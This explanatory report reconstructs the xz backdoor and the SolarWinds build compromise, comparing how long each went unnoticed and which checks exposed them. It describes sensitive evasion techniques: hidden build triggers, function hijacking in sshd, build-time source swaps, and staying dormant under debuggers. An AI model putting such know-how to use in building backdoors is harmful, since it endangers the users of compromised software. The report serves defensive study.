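1. When someone prepared to build xz from the tarball, the altered helper searched the folders for a file containing a certain pattern. It found one of the test files, which the README described as deliberately corrupt.
2. The helper repaired the file by swapping a few byte values, decompressed it, and ran the short script inside.
3. This script cut pieces out of the second test file, undid a simple cipher, and decompressed a much longer script.
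4. The longer script checked what kind of build was under way. If the conditions were right, it edited the build instructions so that the finished library would include the hidden code.

The script inserted the backdoor only if xz was being built on Linux for a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, with the GCC compiler and the GNU linker. The build also had to be part of making a Debian package or an RPM package, the format that Fedora uses. A developer who just compiled xz on her own machine therefore got a library without the backdoor. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

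Reading the whole repository would therefore not have revealed the trigger. The source archives that GitHub generates for each release did not contain it either. Reproducible builds would not have helped people who started from the same tarball, because they would all have reproduced the backdoor. Collin has since decided to leave the eight malicious commits in the project's history because the files are harmless without the trigger.

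Comparing the tarball with the repository would have revealed the altered helper, but mixed in with many legitimate differences. When Collin checked Jia Tan's earlier tarballs, he had to account for updated translation files, a generated change log, and PDFs that contained their creation times.

Collin had made a similar comparison once before. Ahead of the 5.4.5 release, he noticed that Jia Tan's tarball recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. Jia Tan had apparently used the wrong one of two packaging commands but would not admit it, though that would have been the easiest way to stop the questions. Collin built his own tarball, compared it with Jia Tan's, found nothing else wrong, and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for version 5.6.0 should have shown him the altered helper, though he might not have recognised it as an attack.

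### From a compression library to the SSH server

Administrators use SSH to log in to computers remotely. On most Linux machines, the program that accepts these connections is `sshd`, part of the OpenSSH project, which does not use liblzma. But Debian and several other distributions modify `sshd` to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises other services, once `sshd` is ready. The modified `sshd` loads a systemd library, and in early 2024 that library loaded liblzma, which `sshd` itself did not need. The SSH server on these systems therefore ran code from xz every time it started.

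When a program starts, Linux fills in a table with the addresses of the functions it uses from libraries. On a well-protected system, Linux then makes the table read-only so that an attacker cannot redirect a function later. The backdoor took control through the ifunc code, which runs before the table is locked. It then waited for the entry for `RSA_public_decrypt`, which `sshd` uses to check a user's cryptographic key, and replaced the address with that of its own code.

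From then on, the hidden code checked the key data in each such login. If the data came from someone with the attacker's private key, the code ran the instructions inside. Otherwise it apparently passed the request to the real function, and the login went ahead as usual.

Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site, reported that the key holder could run any command on the server or log in with any username and password. The backdoor also kept these connections out of the server's logs and prevented anyone who recorded one from replaying it. No one else who discovered an infected server could have used the backdoor without the private key.

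### Warnings and excuses

Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on February 24, 2024. The same day, users of Gentoo, another distribution, reported crashes. Cox attributes these to an ordinary bug in the new ifunc code, since Gentoo does not modify `sshd` and so did not have the backdoor.

The backdoor itself caused the next sign. On March 4, Valgrind, a tool that checks whether a running program uses memory properly, began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions. The errors pointed to the function through which the backdoor started. Freund later explained that the hidden code relied on a slightly different memory layout from the one on some systems.

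Jia Tan dealt with all of this as a busy maintainer would. On March 5, Jia Tan committed two genuine fixes for the ifunc bug. On March 8, Jia Tan committed a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors, which Cox calls "a misdirection, but an effective one". The actual fix followed on March 9, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files. According to the commit message, the originals had been made with random data on Jia Tan's machine, and the new ones used a fixed seed to make them easier to reproduce. The excuse was clever because a security-minded reviewer would ask for reproducibility.

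Version 5.6.1 came out the same day. It removed revealing function names from the hidden code. It could also load further scripts from any new test file that contained certain markers, so Jia Tan would not need a reason to replace an existing file next time.

These explanations later became evidence against Jia Tan. Freund considered whether somebody had broken into Jia Tan's computer, as attackers had done at SolarWinds, but thought this less likely than Jia Tan's own involvement because the maintainer had discussed the "fixes" on several mailing lists.

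### Was the attacker in a hurry?

On February 29, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a wider effort to reduce its dependencies. The systemd project accepted the change on March 5. It would have cut the connection between xz and `sshd` once distributions adopted it. Cox reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested the attacker knew the change was coming and sped up.

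The dates support this only in part. Version 5.6.0 came out five days before the proposal, and Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to January 22. But developers had mentioned the idea publicly in late January, so Jia Tan could have heard of it before the release. Przymus and Durieux suggest that Jia Tan timed the attack for upcoming Red Hat and Debian releases. Both explanations could be true, and there is no direct evidence from the attacker for either.

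Jia Tan pushed distributions to adopt the new versions. On February 27, Jia Tan began emailing Richard Jones, a Fedora developer, to get xz 5.6 into Fedora 40. On March 25, the Jansen account asked Debian to take 5.6.1, and several other previously unknown addresses supported the request. Debian adopted that version two days later. On March 28, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

Jia Tan was still gaining authority. On March 20, Collin had proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the xz code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Cox sees no sign of bad faith on Collin's part, but the change would have put Jia Tan in a good position to send patches to the kernel.

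### How Freund found it

In *A backdoor in xz*, posted on the news site LWN, andresfreund (2024) says he was measuring small differences in software performance and wanted his test machine to be as idle as possible. He saw that `sshd` was using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts it was handling had wrong usernames and failed immediately. In the popular version of the story, which Mastronardi (2026) tells in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, Freund noticed that his logins had become slow, but Freund says he did not notice anything while logging in.

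He used a profiling tool and found that the time was going into a part of liblzma that the tool could not match to a function name, which made him suspicious. He then remembered an odd Valgrind warning from his automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier, after he had installed some updates. He wrote that finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences".

He measured a failed login at 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. The hidden code spent most of the extra time searching for the functions it would replace. A more efficient search might not have attracted his attention.

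The backdoor was also designed to hinder investigation. When Freund started `sshd` by hand, the slowdown disappeared, because the hidden code stayed inactive if environment settings indicated a terminal session or certain debugging tools. He had to clear those settings to reproduce the slowdown. He first thought someone had tampered with Debian's package, but later traced the code to the official tarballs, which contained an activating line that was missing from the repository.

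Freund warned Debian and a private list of distributors on March 28, 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0, and posted his findings publicly the next day. Because the xz project's maintainer appeared to be involved, he did not send the project a bug report. He stressed in his post that he was not a security researcher and had not worked out everything the code did.

### Which systems had it

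A system was exposed in the way Freund described only if it had a backdoored build of liblzma and its SSH server loaded that library. CNCF TAG Security's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* lists distributions that shipped the affected versions, and Cox identifies which of several distributions modify `sshd`.

| Distribution | Shipped xz 5.6.0 or 5.6.1? | Did its SSH server load liblzma? |
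|---|---|---|
| Debian | In its unstable branch from February 26 and its testing branch from March 5, but not in its stable release | Yes |
| Fedora | In Rawhide, its development version, and the Fedora 40 beta | Yes |
| Ubuntu | In development versions only | Yes |
| openSUSE and Kali | Yes | Not stated |
| Arch | Yes | No |
| Gentoo | Yes | No |
| NixOS | Not stated | No |

Arch and Gentoo had a second protection. The script would normally have stopped before adding the hidden code because neither distribution builds its software as Debian or RPM packages. The package managers Homebrew and pkgsrc also distributed the affected versions.

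Freund noted that most of the distributions with the new versions had them only in pre-release editions. Developers and testers do use those editions, though, and as a precaution Debian shut down its package building and reinstalled the build machines from its stable release. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor, and FOSS Force (2026) writes that there were no confirmed reports of widespread exploitation. But the backdoor could hide its own log entries, so it is difficult to rule out a few undetected uses.

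Collin reviewed the commits from Jia Tan's time on the project, removed ifunc support, and published clean releases on May 29, 2024. Przymus and Durieux report that xz is now more active than before Jia Tan arrived, and that a long-standing contributor has become its second maintainer.

### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody outside the operation seems to know who was behind the backdoor. Soon after the disclosure, The Intercept (2024) quoted a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who saw no indication yet of whether a state, a hacking group or a rogue developer was responsible. FOSS Force and Mastronardi both wrote in July 2026 that the attacker was still unidentified, and Mastronardi argues that this may never change.

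Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, guessed that Jia Tan lived in China and occasionally travelled to work with Israeli intelligence. This theory received a lot of attention, but it was wrong. Colomar based it on the time zone set on the author's computer, which each commit records. Of Jia Tan's 690 commits, 676 used the time zone of China and several of its neighbours, and the other 14 used zones that fit Israel, among other places. In the exchange that followed, Joey Hess, another developer, objected that Collin was listed as the committer on many of the 14.

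Two days later, Colomar found a mistake in his analysis. Some commits he had relied on were Collin's own work, which Jia Tan had apparently reapplied with the original time stamps. In a message that Bachmeyer (2024) quotes in the same thread, Colomar called the pattern a "red herring" and concluded that everything Jia Tan did was consistently in the Chinese time zone. Collin also explains in his notes that he and Jia Tan sometimes agreed to record a change in the other's name, which is another mundane reason for the odd entries. Even the corrected pattern is weak evidence of where Jia Tan was, because anyone can set a computer to any time zone.

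The attack took two and a half years of patient work and used a set of supporting accounts, which suggests a well-funded organisation. Many commentators assume it was a state. That is a reasonable guess, but the public record does not rule out a small group or even one determined person.

### Infected images still in circulation

Some copies of the backdoor remained available after the two releases were withdrawn. Many developers run software in containers, which start from a stored image of an operating system and its programs. In August 2025, *Persistent Risk*, by the software-analysis company Binarly, reported that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, the largest public collection, still contained the backdoor. Images that other people had built on top of these brought the total to more than 35.

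The true number is probably higher, because Binarly checked only a small selection of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories. It looked only for images based on Debian, and did not search for images built on top of the second group. Binarly asked Debian to remove the 12 images, but Debian left them in place as historical development builds that nobody should be using any more. The practical danger is limited because the attacker would need network access to a container running an SSH server, and most containers do not run one.

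## How did SolarWinds ship code that was not in its source?

Intruders put a program on the server that built the products of SolarWinds, a Texas software company. While the compiler was running, the program replaced one source file with a malicious version, and afterwards it put the original back. SolarWinds could therefore have read its entire repository and found nothing wrong. Its customers received only binaries, so they could not compare the release with the source. Anyone could make that comparison for xz, whose release tarballs contained a backdoor trigger that was missing from the public repository.

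The attackers targeted Orion, a SolarWinds product that lets administrators monitor all of an organisation's servers, firewalls and printers from one screen. It was a good target because it connects to everything on a network and often has administrator privileges. MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, records that the US and British governments blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in April 2021. Russia denies involvement.

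### Swapping one file

The security company CrowdStrike helped SolarWinds investigate and analysed the program from the build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, which takes its title from the investigators' name for the program, explains how it worked:

1. SUNSPOT started whenever the server did, under a file name that resembled a normal part of Windows. Once a second, it searched the list of running programs for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that SolarWinds used for its builds.
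2. When it found the tool, it read the tool's start-up instructions from memory and looked for the location of the Orion project. If the tool was building something else, SUNSPOT left it alone.
3. It computed the hash of an Orion source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, and compared it with the value the attackers expected. It also checked the hash of the replacement file, which it carried in encrypted form.
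4. If both hashes were right, it saved a copy of the original and put the replacement in its place before the compiler read it.
5. It waited for the build to finish, restored the original and deleted the copy.

The result was an Orion component that contained SUNBURST, the backdoor intended for SolarWinds' customers. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published in May 2021, confirms that the attackers did not modify the source repository. A developer who opened the file before or after a build would have seen the unaltered version. An AI developer's repository would also be unchanged if a training job read an altered file during one run, or if someone swapped a checkpoint before release.

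Unlike Thompson's corrupted compiler, SolarWinds' compiler correctly translated the file it received, so testing it by diverse double-compiling would not have revealed the backdoor. Rebuilding Orion on a clean machine would have produced a component without the backdoor, but someone would have had to do the rebuild and compare the result with the component SolarWinds shipped.

### Avoiding errors and warnings

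At this stage, the attackers worried mainly that the build would fail and SolarWinds' engineers would investigate. The hash checks reduced that risk. If a developer had edited `InventoryManager.cs`, SUNSPOT would not have used its replacement, which was based on the old version and might no longer have fitted the rest of the code. The check on the replacement kept a decryption error from filling the file with garbage.

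Because of this caution, any routine edit to that one file would have kept SUNBURST out of later builds until the attackers updated SUNSPOT. Thompson's compiler was fragile in the same way because it looked for exact lines of text, but the SolarWinds attackers still had access to the network and could have repaired their program.

Compilers also print warnings about questionable code, and developers may read them in the build log. The attackers therefore put a standard instruction before their additions to turn warnings off and another after them to turn warnings back on. CrowdStrike later took these instructions as a hint about which parts the attackers had edited. The code that launched SUNBURST ran it in the background and ignored any error at launch, so SUNBURST was less likely to disturb Orion.

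Killing SUNSPOT halfway through a swap could have broken the build, so the attackers gave it a stop signal that made it wait for any swap in progress to finish before quitting. SUNSPOT recorded problems as bare step numbers in an encrypted file disguised as a VMware log.

Adam Meyers, who led CrowdStrike's team, said in NPR's investigation *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* that he had hoped to find comments or variable names in the code that hinted at who wrote it, but the attackers had removed every such trace. He said they could also have reconfigured the code for any number of other companies' products.

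### Why the signature was genuine

The attackers' code was already in the component when SolarWinds signed it, so they did not need to steal the company's signing key or forge a signature. Meyers compared this to slipping a razor blade into a peanut butter cup just before the machine seals the wrapper.

Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid, and they had no other way to tell whether the file matched SolarWinds' source code.

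Other defences were also poorly equipped to detect the backdoor. Christopher Krebs, who had run the US agency that protects government networks, told NPR that its detection system, Einstein, caught only known threats. Einstein also did not scan software updates.

### What SUNBURST did on a customer's network

The security company FireEye discovered the SUNBURST backdoor and published the first detailed analysis, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). After its file was written, SUNBURST did nothing for a random delay of 12 to 14 days, so an administrator who tested the update on a spare machine for a week would have seen nothing odd. SUNBURST then checked that it was running inside Orion and that the machine belonged to an organisation's network. It also searched for security and analysis tools. It disabled some of them, and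 if it found certain others running, it stopped and tried again later.

SUNBURST then looked up an internet name ending in avsvmcloud.com, a domain the attackers controlled. The first part of the name contained an encoded version of the victim's network name, so the attackers could tell from the lookup who had installed the update. Some of their replies made SUNBURST shut down for good, while others directed it to a server that could send it commands to copy files, run programs, change settings or restart the machine.

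The backdoor disguised this traffic as coming from the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate part of the product, and stored its findings in Orion's own settings files. The replies it received looked like ordinary technical data, with the commands scattered among long identification numbers. To anyone monitoring the network, the Orion server would have appeared to behave normally, except that it was contacting an unfamiliar address.

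### When did the attack begin?

The estimated date of the first intrusion became earlier as the investigation continued. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, begins its timeline in September 2019, the date of the earliest suspicious activity found by then. In its May update, SolarWinds said that the attackers had been in its systems for at least nine months before a test in October 2019. Tucker (2021), in *Hackers targeted SolarWinds earlier than previously known*, reports that the company's chief executive also gave January 2019 as the date of "very early recon activities". January 2019 is therefore the better date for first access, though earlier activity may have gone undetected.

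SolarWinds says it does not know exactly how the attackers got in. Its three leading explanations are an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and a deception such as a phishing email. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds for allegedly misleading investors about its security. The agency's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the attackers used stolen credentials to log in to the company's remote-access network from a device the company did not manage. An engineer had warned colleagues about this gap in 2018. The two accounts are compatible, because guessing or phishing could have supplied the credentials.

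No court tried these allegations. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). The complaint is still useful because it quotes many internal messages, but the SEC chose which ones to include.

Before using a real backdoor, the attackers tested whether they could get any code into Orion. Meyers traced the test code to September 12, 2019. It only checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or 64-bit processor and returned a zero or a one. Altered but harmless files with a genuine SolarWinds signature reached customers on October 10, according to a news report quoted in *Latest on the SVR's SolarWinds Hack* (Schneier, 2021). The SEC dates the trial run to November, which is probably a mistake because customers already had the files by then.

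The hackers were still active during the next five months, when NPR writes that they disappeared, though they may have stopped altering Orion. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that they acquired most of the operation's internet domains between December 2019 and March 2020. The SEC also alleges that they copied SolarWinds staff's emails from December 2019, taking about 7 million by the end of 2020.

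| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Attackers are inside SolarWinds' network | SolarWinds, Tucker |
| October 10, 2019 | Customers receive files with a harmless test change | Schneier |
| December 6, 2019 | Attackers acquire avsvmcloud.com | Unit 42 |
| February 20, 2020 | Attackers compile SUNSPOT and begin inserting SUNBURST | CrowdStrike, SolarWinds |
| March 24, 2020 | SolarWinds signs the backdoored component that FireEye later analyses | FireEye |
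| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases the affected versions | SolarWinds |
| June 2020 | Attackers remove SUNBURST from the build environment | SolarWinds |
| December 12, 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack | SolarWinds |

Removing SUNBURST from the build environment left it on customers' machines, but anyone who examined a new build after June would have found it clean.

### Near misses

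In late May 2020, the US Department of Justice noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial of Orion. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes *Wired*'s account of what followed. The department asked Mandiant, FireEye's investigations business, to find out whether someone had hacked the server, and also brought in Microsoft. Investigators suspected that an attacker had broken into that one server, perhaps through a flaw in Orion. SolarWinds' engineers searched their code for a flaw but found none. Contact ended in July with the traffic still unexplained, and the department bought Orion in August.

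The engineers could not have found the malicious code by searching the source, because it was never there. But they seem to have come very close to finding it. According to the SEC, SolarWinds traced the traffic to Orion's BusinessLayer component, which contained SUNBURST, and found that it was trying to send details of the customer's network to an outside website. If the engineers had taken apart the shipped file, as FireEye did in December, they would probably have found the backdoor six months earlier.

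The complaint calls this customer "Agency A", but testimony quoted in it identifies the customer as the Justice Department. One employee worried in a message that "we have exploit somewhere" and that other cases had gone unnoticed. The company's head of security thought that either the attacker was already in the customer's system or someone was studying Orion to use it in larger attacks. Neither explanation involved a compromised build. SolarWinds rated the incident 0 on a scale of 0 to 3.

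The attackers removed SUNBURST from the build environment in the same month that SolarWinds began investigating this report. If the SEC is right that the attackers were copying the security team's emails, they may have known about the investigation. The timing could also be a coincidence, since they already had more victims than they could use.

Volexity, a security company in Washington, also had a chance to catch the backdoor in early July. Its founder, Steven Adair, told NPR that his team traced suspicious activity on a client's computers and suspected a bad SolarWinds update. The team was right, but it did not think it had enough evidence to report its suspicion. A reader's comment under Schneier's 2023 post quotes Volexity as explaining that the machines had been restarted several times before the team arrived, which erased any evidence in their memory.

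Palo Alto Networks stopped an attack on one of its own Orion servers. Unit 42 reports that the server looked up the attackers' domain on September 29, 2020. On October 5 it made a second connection and downloaded a malicious program, which the company's security software blocked when it tried to run. Staff isolated the server, told SolarWinds, and concluded that the incident was a one-off.

SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, told NPR that the two companies' security teams worked on that report together but closed the case when they could not identify a supply-chain attack. In the SEC's account, staff at "Firm B", apparently Palo Alto Networks, asked whether SolarWinds had seen Orion behave like this before. Several SolarWinds employees had already noticed the resemblance to the Justice Department's case, but the employee on the call said no, then messaged a colleague, "Well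 I just lied." An honest answer might have led the investigators to compare the two cases and look harder at the component they had in common.

After the attack became public, SolarWinds reviewed its support records and said in January 2021 that two earlier cases might be related to SUNBURST. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, which matches the Justice Department's case, and it dated the second to November. These are probably the two incidents in the SEC's complaint. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the court dismissed the SEC's claims about how SolarWinds had rated their severity. That ruling concerned the company's legal duties, and it doesn't change the fact that two customers had reported the same component contacting places it should not have.

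### The second phone

The investigation that finally succeeded began when someone on FireEye's security team noticed that an employee seemed to have two phones registered on the company's network. They called the employee, who had not registered the second one.

Over the next few weeks, FireEye found that an intruder had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences, about 300 of them according to Krebs on Security (2020). FireEye traced the intrusion to its copy of SolarWinds' Orion software. It decompiled the software, converting the binary back into something close to readable source, and found the malicious code. FireEye phoned SolarWinds' head of security on Saturday, December 12, and both companies disclosed the breach the next day.

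Mandiant had investigated SUNBURST traffic at the Justice Department months before its parent company, FireEye, found the backdoor. FireEye had a stronger reason to persist because it knew someone had broken into its network and taken valuable tools, and it needed to find out how. The Justice Department knew only of an unexplained connection from a trial server.

Once the analysis was public, defenders could use the backdoor's controls to disable it. Unit 42 reports that Microsoft and other companies took over avsvmcloud.com on December 15 and used it to send SUNBURST a shutdown command.

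### How many customers did the attackers exploit?

Roughly 18,000 organisations received the backdoor. News reports often say that the attack hit all of them, but the attackers went on to exploit only some. SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers, of which about 33,000 used Orion. In a December 2020 filing quoted by Krebs on Security, it said that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version.

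SolarWinds later explained that it had based this figure on downloads. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the attackers. The attackers followed up on only a few of the rest. In May 2021, SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. A month earlier, NPR had reported Ramakrishna's estimate of about 100 companies, including Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, and about a dozen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Pentagon.

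The lower estimate comes from a sample of internet lookups and counts customers whose servers communicated with the attackers. These presumably include Palo Alto Networks, which blocked the attack and says it lost no data. The estimate excludes organisations that the same group attacked in other ways. Unit 42 quotes a US government alert about suspected break-ins where investigators had found no affected copy of Orion.

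The gap between the two figures shows how selective the attackers were, but it shouldn't reassure the other customers much. Those with a working copy of SUNBURST and an internet connection were open to attack for months, and the attackers chose not to proceed.

### What SolarWinds changed

SolarWinds first tightened access by extending multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password), reducing employees' privileges, and restricting traffic between parts of its network. These measures would have made it harder to enter with a stolen password and to move from the office network to the build servers. They might not have stopped this group, which, according to MITRE, used stolen keys and cookies to get around multi-factor authentication at other organisations.

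SolarWinds also redesigned its build system. Its paper *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes a system that creates a fresh environment for each task and destroys it afterwards. SUNSPOT depended on a long-lived server, where a scheduled task restarted it after every reboot. In the new system, the attackers would have had to infect each new environment or tamper with whatever creates them.

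The change most relevant to SUNSPOT is the use of parallel builds. In its May 2021 update, SolarWinds said it was building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and checking the results against one another. If SUNSPOT had been in only one environment, only that build would have contained SUNBURST, and the mismatch would have revealed the swap before release. To avoid detection, attackers would need to make the same change in every environment, which separate credentials make harder for an intruder with one stolen account or a dishonest employee with access to only one system.

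In the later description, the three environments have more distinct jobs. One performs the standard build, a second validates it while cut off from the internet, and the third runs security scans. The description does not make clear how many independent builds the company now compares, but two would be enough to expose a change made in only one of them.

Comparing builds can reveal tampering only if untampered builds match. SolarWinds therefore changed its compilation process to make the output deterministic. In a June 2022 announcement, the company presented this as one of the new system's four principles. Without deterministic output, the engineers would face the kind of harmless mismatches that took up so much of Wheeler's time with GCC, and they might learn to ignore mismatches.

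SolarWinds now also signs a record of each build step and checks these records before release. This would help catch someone who skipped a step or slipped in a file from elsewhere, but it might not have caught SUNSPOT. The records could have correctly shown that the server fetched the right source and ran the right compiler. SUNSPOT swapped `InventoryManager.cs` only during the build, so a hash of the file taken before or after would also have been correct. To catch the swap, the system would have had to record the file's contents as the compiler read them, with a tool SUNSPOT could not alter.

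Scanning would have been less dependable. Source code scanners would have checked only the clean repository. A scan of the finished component had a better chance of catching the backdoor, but SUNBURST was new and looked much like the legitimate code around it. A brief trial run would have ended before SUNBURST's two-week delay was over.

None of these changes would stop malicious code that a developer had put into the repository and a colleague had approved. Every environment would build it, and the results would match. Customers don't have Orion's source code, so they can't repeat the comparison and still have to trust SolarWinds to do it properly.

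## How long did each go unnoticed, and what kind of check found it?

The xz attack went unnoticed for 881 days counting from Jia Tan's first patch, but for only 33 counting from the first release that contained the backdoor.

The table shows the time from several starting events to recognition, the day somebody understood that the software contained a backdoor. For xz, that was March 28, 2024, when Freund warned Debian. For SolarWinds, it was December 12, 2020, when FireEye told the company what it had found in Orion.

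| Case | Starting event | Date | Time to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | Latest date for the finished code | June 19, 1975 | No firm figure |
| xz | Jia Tan's first patch | October 29, 2021 | 881 days |
| xz | Jia Tan known to have commit access | December 30, 2022 | 454 days |
| xz | First backdoored release | February 24, 2024 | 33 days |
| SolarWinds | First known access | January 2019 | 681 to 711 days |
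| SolarWinds | First breach, as dated in early 2021 | September 4, 2019 | 465 days |
| SolarWinds | Harmless test change reaches customers | October 10, 2019 | 429 days |
| SolarWinds | First SUNBURST build | February 20, 2020 | 296 days |
| SolarWinds | Signing of the component FireEye analysed | March 24, 2020 | 263 days |

The exact September date comes from The Hacker News (2021). GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the US Congress's audit office, gives only the month of the first access, as SolarWinds did.

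The longest figures for xz and SolarWinds measure different things. Jia Tan's first patch to xz added a harmless settings file, so reviewers had no attack to find. Most of the 848 days between that patch and version 5.6.0 reflect the attacker's patience more than anyone else's vigilance. The SolarWinds intruders were never authorized to be on the network, so better monitoring might have exposed them from the start. Counting from the first backdoored release gives a fairer comparison: 33 days for xz and about 263 for SolarWinds.

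An operation may also have started earlier than its reconstructed starting date, because that date depends on which records survive. GAO reports that federal agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. SolarWinds' own timeline at the time began in September 2019, and Unit 42 traced the operation to August from the registration of one internet domain. Both dates were at least seven months too late.

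The start and end dates of Thompson's compiler backdoor are both uncertain. Cox cites John Mashey's recollection that his group got the compiler some weeks after he read the novel *Shockwave Rider*, which came out in early 1975. The surviving files, dated June 1975, lack the bug that made the compiler grow, so the version Mashey's group took was probably a little older. Ritchie said the backdoor lasted several months. The usual reference point is Thompson's lecture in October 1983, eight years and four months after the date on the files, but Mashey and Ritchie had already discussed the backdoor online by then. That interval reflects when Thompson chose to speak publicly more than how long the backdoor went undetected.

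### Symptoms came well before recognition

People saw signs of both modern attacks long before anyone understood them. Valgrind began reporting errors in xz nine days after the first backdoored release, but nobody recognized the backdoor for another 24 days, nearly three-quarters of the time from release to discovery. The Justice Department noticed strange traffic from Orion in late May 2020, about three months after the first SUNBURST build, but nobody recognized the attack for roughly another 200 days, about two-thirds of the time from build to discovery.

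The Justice Department, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks each saw part of the SolarWinds attack before FireEye announced it, but each attributed what it saw to something smaller or left it unexplained. The Washington Times (2021) quoted Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, as saying that neither the government's cybersecurity agencies nor anyone else had detected the attack before FireEye's announcement. He was right in the sense that nobody had recognized the attack for what it was.

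FireEye's own first clue, a second phone registered in an employee's name, was also easy to dismiss. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that employees often register a second phone when a popular new model comes out. The security team checked anyway, in late November. More than 100 employees then worked on the investigation, and they took Orion apart only after exhausting almost every other lead on how the intruder had got in. Few companies could investigate on that scale, and fewer would do so because of one unexplained connection from a trial server.

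Even FireEye was slow to detect the intrusion. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* reports Mandia's testimony that the attackers would be active for a few hours and then stay away for a week. Such short visits give monitoring software little activity to detect.

### What gave the attacks away

Side effects of the attackers' code exposed both Thompson's compiler backdoor and the xz backdoor. The clues were a growing file and a stray function name in Thompson's case, and memory errors and slow logins in the case of xz. An odd error also exposed the harmless trap door in Multics.

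The attackers exposed SUNBURST when they used it to break into a security company and registered a phone there, which set off the company's alarm for such registrations.

Attackers can remove side effects by writing better code. For example, Thompson's surviving version no longer grows, and Jia Tan replaced the files that caused the Valgrind errors within 14 days of the first backdoored release. Signs of use are harder to remove, because an attacker must eventually use a backdoor to gain anything from it. But defenders who wait for those signs may find the backdoor only after it has done damage, and they won't find one that hasn't been used yet.

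Source review, signature checks and the makers' tests before release did not expose any of the three backdoors. Reviewers could see only clean source or unreadable test files, and the signatures on xz and Orion were genuine.

However, testing helped somewhat in the xz case. Nobody had designed the tests to find backdoors, but they exposed the new version to people who measured how it ran. The errors and slow logins appeared while Debian and Fedora had that version only in their pre-release editions, so most of their users never received it.

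In all three cases, investigators learned what was wrong by examining the files that people ran or built from, but they did so only because something, such as a slow login or a second phone, had made them suspicious. A routine comparison between source and release would not have required such a clue.

### How much luck is enough?

Freund said that finding the xz backdoor took many coincidences. Such coincidences become more likely as more people use the software. As a hypothetical example, suppose each tester has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of noticing a problem and pursuing it. With 1,000 testers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63%. With ten testers, it is about 1%. An accidental discovery in a package used by nearly every Linux distribution is therefore a poor guide to the chance of one in software that a few people run inside one company.

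The FireEye discovery was less accidental, since the company had set up the alarm and trained the people who responded to it. Everyone else was lucky that the attackers chose FireEye. Mandia testified that the other victims did not know of the break-in until the authorities or a business partner told them.

### Cases found in other ways

Reading source code has exposed at least one backdoor. Programmers at Borland, a software company, built a fixed username and password into its InterBase database, and anyone who knew them could take control of the data. InterBase shipped with them from 1994. Borland published the source code in July 2000, outside developers found the password, and the public learned of it in January 2001. The password had lasted more than six years while the code was closed, but it lasted only about six months after the code was published. This was an easy case for reviewers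 because the password was in the source code, undisguised.

Eddie Tipton better fits the ordinary idea of an insider. He was in charge of information security at an American lottery association, and he added code to its random number generator that made the winning numbers predictable on certain dates. The first drawing he is known to have rigged was in 2005, but police did not arrest him until January 2015. The investigation began after someone tried to claim a multimillion-dollar jackpot from a December 2010 drawing without revealing who had bought the ticket. As with SUNBURST, people noticed what the attacker did with the backdoor before they examined the software.

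A routine integrity check exposed the attack on Codecov, in which attackers replaced a file that customers downloaded. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, a security company's blog post, says a user warned Codecov in April 2021 that the file did not match its published checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents. This check works when an attacker replaces a file after its maker has computed the checksum, but does not replace the checksum too. Like the signature check, it would have passed the backdoored Orion component.

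### How long do malicious packages last?

Programmers download most of their dependencies from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Attackers publish malicious packages there or take over existing ones, so researchers have many more cases to count.

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), by Ohm and colleagues, measured the time from a malicious package's upload to the advisory that identified it, for packages dating from November 2015 to November 2019. The average was 209 days and the median was 67, because a few very long cases raised the average. The longest time was 1,216 days, for a package whose attacker had taken over an abandoned project. The shortest was minus one day, because the package was affected by another one that had already been reported.

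Some later cases went unnoticed for even longer. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to analyse malicious Python packages, mentions a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service. It had been on PyPI since March 2021 and had 37,100 downloads when somebody discovered it in November 2024.

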